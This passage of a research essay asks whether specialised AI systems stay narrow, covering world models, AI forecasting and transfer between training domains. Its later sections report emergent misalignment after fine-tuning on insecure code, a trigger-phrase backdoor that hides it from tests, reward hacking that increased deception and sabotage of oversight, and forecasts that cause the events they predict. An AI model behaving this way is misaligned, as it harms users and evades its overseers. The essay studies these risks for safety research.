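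When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the city implied by the random-walk network's routes, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They concluded that none of the networks had come close to recovering the map. However, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internals and found an accurate map. From its internal activity, they could reliably identify 99.6% of the intersections. They could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to in 89.2% of cases. The network's problem was keeping track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long routes the wrong pattern sometimes dominates. Strengthening the correct pattern raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

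The original conclusion still looks right for the network trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections. Shortest routes probably show too few of the ways to move around a city. The training task also matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues trained networks to predict several steps ahead (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, 2026). This made the networks' internal states more similar for routes with a shared future, but it also encouraged impossible shortcuts. Tying each prediction to the network's actual later states reduced the shortcuts and helped the networks handle detours.

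The reply from Beckmann and colleagues matters for any safety argument that depends on a system not having learned something. A failure may only mean that the system doesn't reliably use the information it has learned, and a later improvement could make that information usable without new training data. An inspector who saw the random-walk network fail on detours could easily have decided that it had no map.

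### Planetary orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also explains much else. The researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

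The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples, including one that ignored distance. It found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses and positions.

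This test was partly unfair because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network had little chance to infer it. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. They found a similar pattern in Othello, where networks fine-tuned to report the whole board often gave a wrong board that still allowed the correct set of next moves. The networks seemed to have kept roughly as much of the board as their original task needed.

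Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the 2025 experiment represented positions. The experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network first had to learn which bins were adjacent, which it did only roughly. Liu's team instead used ordinary numbers, on a simpler set of orbits, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

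What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as Kepler might have done, while with only two it represented the force almost perfectly, as Newton might have. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose that network, even though its knowledge was less general. The experiment also shows that restricting a system's inputs doesn't always narrow what it learns, since the network given two positions learned the more widely applicable idea.

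Sometimes the data isn't enough to identify the true process. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object moving in a circle of radius 1. Its inward acceleration could be 1/r², as under gravity, or r, as with a spring. The two are equal at r = 1, so they can't be told apart even from an endless, perfect recording of the circle. But if the object were released from rest at r = 2, its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under gravity and 2 with the spring.

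This can't be the whole reason for the 2025 failure, because most of those simulated orbits weren't circles. But it shows that a model may lack a piece of knowledge only because its data never distinguished between two explanations. One new experiment in the same domain could distinguish between them, but more recordings of the circle would not, so the amount of new data is a poor guide to the risk.

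### Why a theorem about general agents doesn't apply

These incomplete models might seem to conflict with a mathematical proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability that taking a certain action in one state will lead to another state. The Othello probes tested for less than this, since they recovered only the current board.

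The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, which the agent can observe fully. The agent has at least two actions, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

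|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to bet on whether a door will open at least k times in 100 attempts. The value of k at which the robot changes its bet shows roughly how often it expects the door to open. Richens and colleagues proved that this doesn't work for agents with only immediate goals, since even a perfect one may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

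The theorem doesn't apply to the systems in this section, for different reasons. The Othello and orbit networks predict sequences and don't pursue goals. A chess engine pursues only the goal of winning and can't be given another, such as moving its king around the board and then losing a rook. Chess also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because captured pieces never come back. The taxi networks come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions, since they choose turns to reach a destination. But the theorem counts reaching one destination as a single-step goal, however many turns it takes, and it gives no useful bound for single-step goals (n = 1).

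Even an engine that met every condition of the theorem would only need a model of its own environment. If it could carry out any sequence of instructions on a chessboard, it would have to model how chess pieces move, but nothing else. The theorem is more relevant to an owner who keeps adding goals in a wider environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything, which is the usual situation outside games. If a supermarket wanted one system to negotiate with suppliers, schedule staff and win back lost customers over many months, the system would probably need some ability to predict how those people would respond to be reliable.

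## Systems that forecast world events

A chess engine gains nothing from a news feed, because the board already determines the best move. A system that predicts whether a shop chain will beat its sales forecast next quarter never has all the information it needs. Sales depend on the weather, wages, rivals' prices, shoppers' tastes, and perhaps a strike at a port. Almost any new data source might improve the prediction a little, so the system's owner always has a reason to add another.

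### Why an ideal forecaster never loses by seeing more

Information theory makes this reason precise. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average amount of information that learning the answer would provide. Its unit is the bit, which is how much one learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a yes-or-no question has probability p of yes, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain.

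Let Y be the outcome, X the data that a forecaster already has, and Z a new source. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the forecaster has seen X. I(Y;Z|X) is how much Z reveals about Y beyond what X revealed. Then

H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X) − I(Y;Z|X).

The last term is never negative, so an extra source can't make an ideal forecaster more uncertain on average because, roughly speaking, the forecaster could always ignore Z. A single report can still make the forecaster less confident. News of a strike might move an investor from 80% confidence back to 60%, but the investor is better informed than before.

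Here is an invented example for the shop chain. Confidence means the probability of the answer that seems more likely, so at 60% confidence the evidence sometimes points to a good quarter and sometimes to a bad one.

| Sources | Confidence | Uncertainty left (bits) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published accounts | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| + news about the chain and its rivals | 60% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
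| + card payments | 70% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| + counts of cars outside the stores | 80% | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Each source raises confidence by ten percentage points, but the news removes only 0.03 bits of uncertainty, while the car counts remove 0.16. An owner judging the project after the first addition might conclude that new sources were hardly worth adding. Even with all of them, most of the original uncertainty remains, so another source could reduce it further.

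The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy in forecasting research. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.16.

### When another source doesn't help

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, but a real system has to estimate them from limited data. If the chain has published forty quarterly results and the owner compares them with several hundred possible inputs, some inputs will match the results by luck. A system that relies on those matches will predict worse than it did without them.

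A real system may also misread a source. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes a language model asked about MATS, an academic programme. The news search mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that instead. The paper also found that models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. Small models may have particular trouble with long inputs. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), giving them all the accumulated news on a question brought no consistent improvement over giving them only the latest item.

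Other sources repeat information the forecaster already has. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability and already reflects much of the news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models given only market data did almost as well on average as models also given news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, also concludes that prices reduce the value of searching for news, but its figures support this only weakly. Search improved the system's Brier score by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it.

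Finally, using more sources takes money and time. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two search methods on 37 events. A system that first worked out which facts it needed made about 12 searches per question, against 24 for one that searched broadly before estimating. The targeted system's initial estimates were also slightly more accurate (0.080 against 0.088, where lower is better). An owner may therefore do better with a few well-chosen sources than with everything available, but still needs access to whichever source turns out to matter.

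### Forecasting with and without the news

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that searched for news before answering. A language model split each question into smaller ones, searched for articles, discarded the irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. On 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, the full system had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the platforms' human users. The system scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without fine-tuning or news, so the news accounted for most of the improvement.

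Some other early studies found no benefit from search. *AIA Forecaster* attributes this partly to crude methods. With the weaker of two search services, a few queries fixed in advance barely improved the score, from 0.123 to 0.122. With the better service and follow-up queries allowed, the system reached 0.114. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open, the system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system must often have given high probabilities to outcomes that were wrong.

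*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger models. It recorded what four search services returned every two days for 150 open market questions, then gave the same results to several models. No model beat a constant forecast of 50% without the search results, and every model improved with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, for example, improved from 0.300 to 0.218, though the market price still did better at 0.176. Switching Gemini to another search service changed its score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four main models differed by only 0.027 when given identical search results.

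Tao and colleagues also examined the cases in which a model forecast much less accurately than the market. They attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. This ratio is rough because the attributions were made by a model that knew the outcomes. In one case, every search service returned predictions that a music album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders apparently used sales tracking or streaming counts, which the search services didn't supply. An owner who read this finding would probably start by buying the missing data feed.

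These results come from questions that were still open when the researchers collected the evidence. Tests on past questions are faster, but they require an input restriction that hides everything published after the forecast date. The obvious method, a search engine's date filter, works badly. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events, the filtered results nearly stated the outcome for between 43% and 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Some pages had no date, and others kept an old date after an update. With the worst filter, Gemini scored an unrealistically good 0.080.

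Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, used a stricter method. They combined an archive of pages saved before the forecast date with web pages that a separate model had screened for later information. Across 287 questions, retrieval improved all eight models they tested. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, improved its score from about 0.209 to 0.173 (lower is better). The archive alone accounted for about four fifths of the improvement, so leaked answers can't explain most of it.

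How much a model improved was closely related to how many pages it read and hardly at all to how well it forecast without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained relatively little. Averaged over the models, retrieval turned forecasts that were worse than a constant 50% into better ones on 41 questions, but did the reverse on another 11, seven of which concerned finance. In one case that was traced, several models relied on an unofficial report over a newer official statement. Adding the screened web pages to the archive brought no clear further gain overall, probably because the two sources contained much of the same information.

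### How close AI forecasters are to people

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people do. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

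The human side of this comparison dates from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from it. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*, on behalf of its superforecasters. Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*, which is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. By August it had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price. A system's good score on those questions may therefore reflect the traders' forecasting ability more than its own.

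In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and bots answer the same new questions, so the bots aren't compared with an old human baseline. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest gap as 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus competition open to the public, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

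Successful bots tend to use more research services. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports a correlation of 0.42 between the number of services a bot used and its score in an autumn 2025 tournament. Prize winners averaged 1.75 services and other entrants 1.00. The correlation may partly reflect effort, since winners also made about four times as many model calls per question. No single service was consistently best, so bot makers have a reason to connect several.

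### Car parks and company earnings

Long before language models could forecast, investors were supplementing company accounts and ordinary market reports with other information, which they call alternative data. For example, data companies count the cars in satellite images of retailers' car parks and sell the counts to investors. Zsolt Katona and colleagues, in a study subtitled *Evidence from Outer Space*, found that changes in these counts helped predict major US retailers' results before the companies published them. Investors with access to the counts could trade profitably, partly at the expense of individual investors without access.

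*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test similar to the shop-chain example. The startup, Samaya, predicted the quarterly revenue or earnings of 50 large companies. For 40 of them, its forecast was closer than the average forecast of professional analysts. The test covered only one quarter, and the 50 results aren't independent, since if analysts misjudged the economy, it would affect their forecasts for many companies at once.

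Samaya's system had just beaten the analysts on four companies out of five, relying on public filings, news and interviews. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that the system typically lost on very large companies, about which analysts have plenty of private research. Even after this result, Raghu said the company would probably add analysts' notes to the system's training data, but worried that this might also teach it to stay close to the consensus.

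### From more inputs to dangerous behaviour

The evidence above mainly supports the claim that more inputs help forecasters. It gives less support to two separate claims, that more inputs produce a broad world model and that a broad world model produces dangerous behaviour. The argument that forecasters become dangerous as their inputs grow depends on all three.

The claim that more inputs produce a broad world model is much less certain. The retrieval experiments don't show this, because they add news to the context of models that already have broad knowledge from pre-training, and the weights stay the same. Some useful inputs can also be interpreted without a broad model. A program that counts cars and multiplies the total by average spending may improve a sales forecast while representing nothing else about shoppers.

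A forecaster's breadth probably depends more on the range of questions it must answer than on the number of sources it uses. To answer one yes-or-no question, it only has to estimate the probability of a yes, given its sources. It can discard everything in them that doesn't affect that estimate, much as the Othello networks kept roughly as much of the board as their task required. A system that must forecast elections, album sales and central bank decisions can discard far less.

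Inputs can still broaden a system indirectly if its owner switches to a general-purpose model to use them, as with the supermarket's news feed. Metaculus's results suggest that the owner will choose a strong model, because the choice of underlying model affected a bot's performance most in its first four tournaments.

A source may also continue to influence a system after it is removed. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested a language model on numerical forecasts. Removing news and background text made the ordinary model about 11% less accurate, but versions guided by written rules became slightly more accurate. Another model had written those rules after reviewing earlier forecasts along with the news. One explanation in the paper is that the rules already contained the useful information from the news. If so, disconnecting a source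 wouldn't fully restore the earlier, narrower system.

Good forecasts are weak evidence that a system has the kind of world model planning needs, because a planner has to predict what would happen if someone acted differently. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is now using a strategy game to study the problem, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

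None of these forecasting studies tests whether a broad world model produces dangerous behaviour. The reason to suspect a connection is that a system that understands people and institutions has the knowledge it would need to manipulate them. But a forecaster can know a great deal and still only output a probability. Metaculus's own bots, for example, read pages of news and output a single percentage. This resembles Drexler's view that broad knowledge can serve a narrow task, and it is a strong argument against the view that knowledge alone makes a system dangerous. However, the system's safety then depends on restricting its actions, and even outputting a single number can affect the world.

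Suppose a system publishes the probability that a struggling bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 10%. If it publishes 98%, they withdraw their money and the true probability becomes 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a better expected Brier score (0.02 compared with 0.09, where lower is better). Training that scored the system on its published forecasts would therefore favour the forecast that causes the bank run, even if nobody had given the system a goal beyond accuracy. Training only on past events would avoid this incentive, because a forecast can't change an outcome that has already happened.

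Forecasting systems also take actions. A model that searches the web does so, if only by sending queries. The bot that won the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament could use software that operates a web browser, and Wang and colleagues ran some of their models inside Codex and Claude Code, tools made for writing and running programs. Owners may also want a system to act on its forecasts. Tao and colleagues tried this in a simulation by showing Gemini the market's prices and letting it buy and sell contracts. This required no new model, though Gemini made no significant profit.

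## Experiments on narrow training and transfer between domains

Nearly all the AI forecasters described above ran on general-purpose models, so their scores don't show whether a model trained only to forecast could have matched them. If a strong specialist model needs broad training, few training restrictions are likely to last. Researchers have tested whether specialists need broad training, using small artificial tasks and a few real specialist models. They have also studied how narrow training transfers to other subjects.

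### Learning a hard task through easier ones

Michaud and colleagues used a parity puzzle in which a network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits, called control bits, select which of the remaining digits, called task bits, determine the answer. The answer is 1 if the selected task bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. The network has to learn which task bits go with which control bit.

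A small invented version has two control bits and four task bits. The network counts the ones in the first two task bits when only the first control bit is on, in the last two when only the second is on, and in all four when both are on. The correct answer is 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If the task bits are 1011, the first pair contains a single one, so its answer is 1, and the last pair contains two ones, so its answer is 0. All four bits contain three ones, so the combined answer is 1. A network that can already solve both simple tasks needs only to compare their answers, because the total is odd exactly when the two answers differ.

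The experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each of the four simple tasks depended on four task bits, and the combined task depended on all 16 of those bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

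Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that uses 15 of the 16 relevant digits does no better than guessing, so small improvements don't show up in its score. The simple tasks require only four digits at a time. Networks with two intermediate layers also learned the combined task more often than networks with one (27 of 40 against 19) and much faster. This fits the explanation that one layer solves the simple tasks and the next combines the answers.

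Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars work without training on a huge collection of text. The extra training data in the experiment consisted entirely of parts of the target task. By analogy, a system that designs bridges might need to learn arithmetic and geometry first, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs psychology. The result therefore supports including a subject's prerequisites in the training data much more than it supports the view that every strong specialist has to start as a general model.

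### Cutting a general model down to one skill

A developer who does need broad training could train a general model and then remove everything except the skill they want. One way to do this is pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Pruning would work cleanly if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network, but skills often share neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained parity networks on two unrelated families of tasks and then pruned them to keep only one. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often brought back part of the unwanted one. That training was too short to teach a combined task from scratch, so some of what the network had learned for the unwanted skill must have survived. How much survived varied with the network's random starting point. When the researchers first trained the network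 with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

They then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a Python specialist. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting Python code, deleted the least useful ones and retrained the rest on Python. This required less data than training a new model of the same size or training one to imitate a larger model. But after moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least useful. Estimating each neuron's contribution had apparently not isolated a separate group of Python neurons.

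If a random choice of neurons preserves Python ability as well as a targeted choice does, the targeted choice probably isn't selecting what the model forgets, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use pruning as a safety measure. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned models only on Python, so the models may have kept many abilities that a domain restriction was meant to remove. The researchers acknowledge this gap and add that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better.

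### Specialists in finance and engineering

BloombergGPT, announced in 2023 by the financial data company Bloomberg, is probably the best-known attempt to build a large language model for one industry. It had 50 billion weights and learned from roughly 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, so nearly half its training data was not about finance. It did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

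Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance. GPT-4 was better at judging the tone of financial news and much better at answering questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was better at picking out the names of people and organisations. Like the mathematics results, this comparison doesn't show that breadth caused GPT-4's advantage, but a bank that wanted those calculations would have had reason to choose GPT-4.

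*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* describes a much narrower model, Mini-Enedina, which has 37.5 million weights and analyses only how machine shafts bend and wear out under load. Its developers generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, solved them with established equations, and kept only the solutions that passed a series of checks. On 6,000 new problems, all its outputs had the right structure and passed the automated check on their numbers, but 15% of those at the hardest of three levels didn't end correctly. When the developers asked it about history or literature, it produced repetitive, incoherent text.

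A user would notice that kind of failure at once, which is an advantage over a general model's plausible mistakes. Mini-Enedina also shows that a language model can learn a technical task without training on internet text. However, this was an easy case, because existing software could already solve every problem in the training data. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineers assessed the answers. The developers didn't compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same 60,000 problems, so their paper doesn't show that a company would get more accurate answers from the narrower model.

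### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Mathematics is convenient for studying transfer because developers often train models on it and can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Many that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains, and some had become worse in them.

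The researchers suspected that the training method made the difference, so they trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned through supervised fine-tuning, reproducing worked solutions written by a larger model. The other learned through reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was right. The scores are percentages.

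| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both taught mathematics and improved the science score, but supervised fine-tuning seriously damaged the other abilities. Huan and colleagues found a possible explanation when they asked the models to write a resignation email. The reinforcement-learning model's email contained 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, while the email from a supervised model contained 158. Many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which are useful in a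 long mathematical solution but not in an email. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that mathematics training harmed skills that don't involve reasoning, and that reinforcement learning harmed them less than supervised fine-tuning did.

However, reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's other abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train two base models, Qwen and Google's Gemma, on a mathematics dataset from the earlier study. This time, Qwen's score fell from 66.2% to 59.6% for following instructions and from 35.8% to 29.1% for recognising invented statements. Its score for using software tools also fell, from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. A developer therefore can't predict even the direction of such changes from knowing only that a model has trained on mathematics.

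Some of the changes affected safety, although none of the training material was about harmful requests. On one test of whether models refuse such requests, supervised training on mathematics reduced Qwen's score from 74.0% to 24.5% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 48.9%. Reinforcement learning reduced the models' scores by 7.7 and 1.2 percentage points, respectively.

As with the taxi networks, a low score doesn't prove that the ability is missing. After supervised training, Qwen's score on one science benchmark fell from 42.2% to zero, yet its score on GPQA, which also tests science, rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. Qwen had probably kept much of its scientific knowledge but stopped giving answers in the required form or within the length limit.

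Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model tries. Let M be the set of strategies that would work on a new question, and S the set that the training favours for questions of that kind. Let π₀ be the original model's probability of choosing a strategy from a set. Then, in a simplified mathematical model, the probability of choosing a strategy that works after training is

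π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S),

where S ∩ M contains the strategies that belong to both sets.

For example, suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts, trial and error on 30%, and a remembered fact on 20%. Mathematics training then eliminates its use of the remembered fact and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion. If only trial and error works on a new question, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If only the remembered fact works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training therefore makes the model more likely to answer one question and unable to answer the other, without teaching it anything new.

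The researchers' observations partly support this account. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different strategies in up to 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear earlier. Either way, mathematics training can bring out an ability that nobody was trying to develop. On the BoxNet puzzle, the share of problems that Qwen could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

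The style of the solutions also seems to matter. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, added short worked solutions to a small model's training, and its scores fell on six of eight general reasoning tests. A larger model trained on only 817 long solutions, with frequent checking and reconsideration, improved by 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on a logic test, relative to its earlier scores. It also began writing much longer answers in other subjects, so it apparently transferred a habit of working at length rather than specific mathematics. However, the two results come from different base models, so the length of the solutions may not explain the whole difference.

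Some abilities improve little with training in other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whether it was trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly when the training data came from the same domain. Transfer between two subjects can thus be strong in one direction and nearly absent in the other, so a developer would have to test each pair separately.

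When one model learns from another, the subject of the training questions is an especially poor guide to what it will learn. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) covers a form of distillation in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model corrects them. Students trained only on questions about programming or science generally became better at mathematics too. Even prompts that only tested whether the student followed instructions could pass on some of the teacher's other abilities. A developer who distils a specialist from a general model may therefore transfer more than the chosen questions seem to cover.

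Alex Cloud and colleagues found a stranger example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although a person checking that the training data stayed within its domain would have found only numbers. This worked when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally failed otherwise.

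### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The most worrying evidence of transfer concerns behaviour rather than ability. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including violent advice and praise for AI rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

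They called this emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show it, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another control, in which a model was trained to write insecure code for requests that gave a harmless educational reason. That model didn't show the effect either, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. The misaligned model seems to have learned something from examples of an assistant giving harmful code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

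Betley's team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned only when the phrase was present, so the model would have looked normal in a test without it.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the main effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

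The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving wrong answers instead of training it on examples of them. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so the rewards can't have specified the broader bad behaviour in any detail. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

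Ordinary training data seems less dangerous. When the same team trained a model on material written by people, it became broadly misaligned only if it had also become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. Training that let a model cheat on real programming tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. A shop that fine-tunes a model on competent grocery orders therefore has little reason to expect broad misalignment, though it would have more reason if it used years of careless or dishonest records.

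### Why the effect might spread

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Reasoning models trained to give bad answers also sometimes wrote that they were playing a different character, such as a "bad boy". On this account, fine-tuning on bad code strengthens a character that the model had already learned from its earlier training, rather than teaching it to be malicious in general.

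*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the good behaviour that developers had trained into the model. One of Wang's experiments counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A GPT-4o variant that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary model, although it had much less safety training to lose. But the variant had still been trained to be a helpful assistant, and some of that behaviour may have eroded.

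OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives some support to this weaker version. The pattern that declined most after training on bad advice was associated with the model's normal role as an assistant, and is usually strongest at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, suppressing individual protective patterns in the original model often caused only limited misalignment. Fine-tuning may therefore cause misalignment both by strengthening bad characters and by weakening the usual one.

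Neither account fully explains why the model doesn't learn to misbehave in only one subject. *Follow the Gradient* summarises research suggesting that the broad solution, misbehaving in every subject, is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. Being a bad assistant everywhere may be a simpler change than being a bad assistant only for code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to find the narrow solution by varying how fast a model learned at each stage of training. None of the 29 schedules tested fitted the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. The experiments covered only one model and one domain, so they don't show that a narrow solution is impossible.

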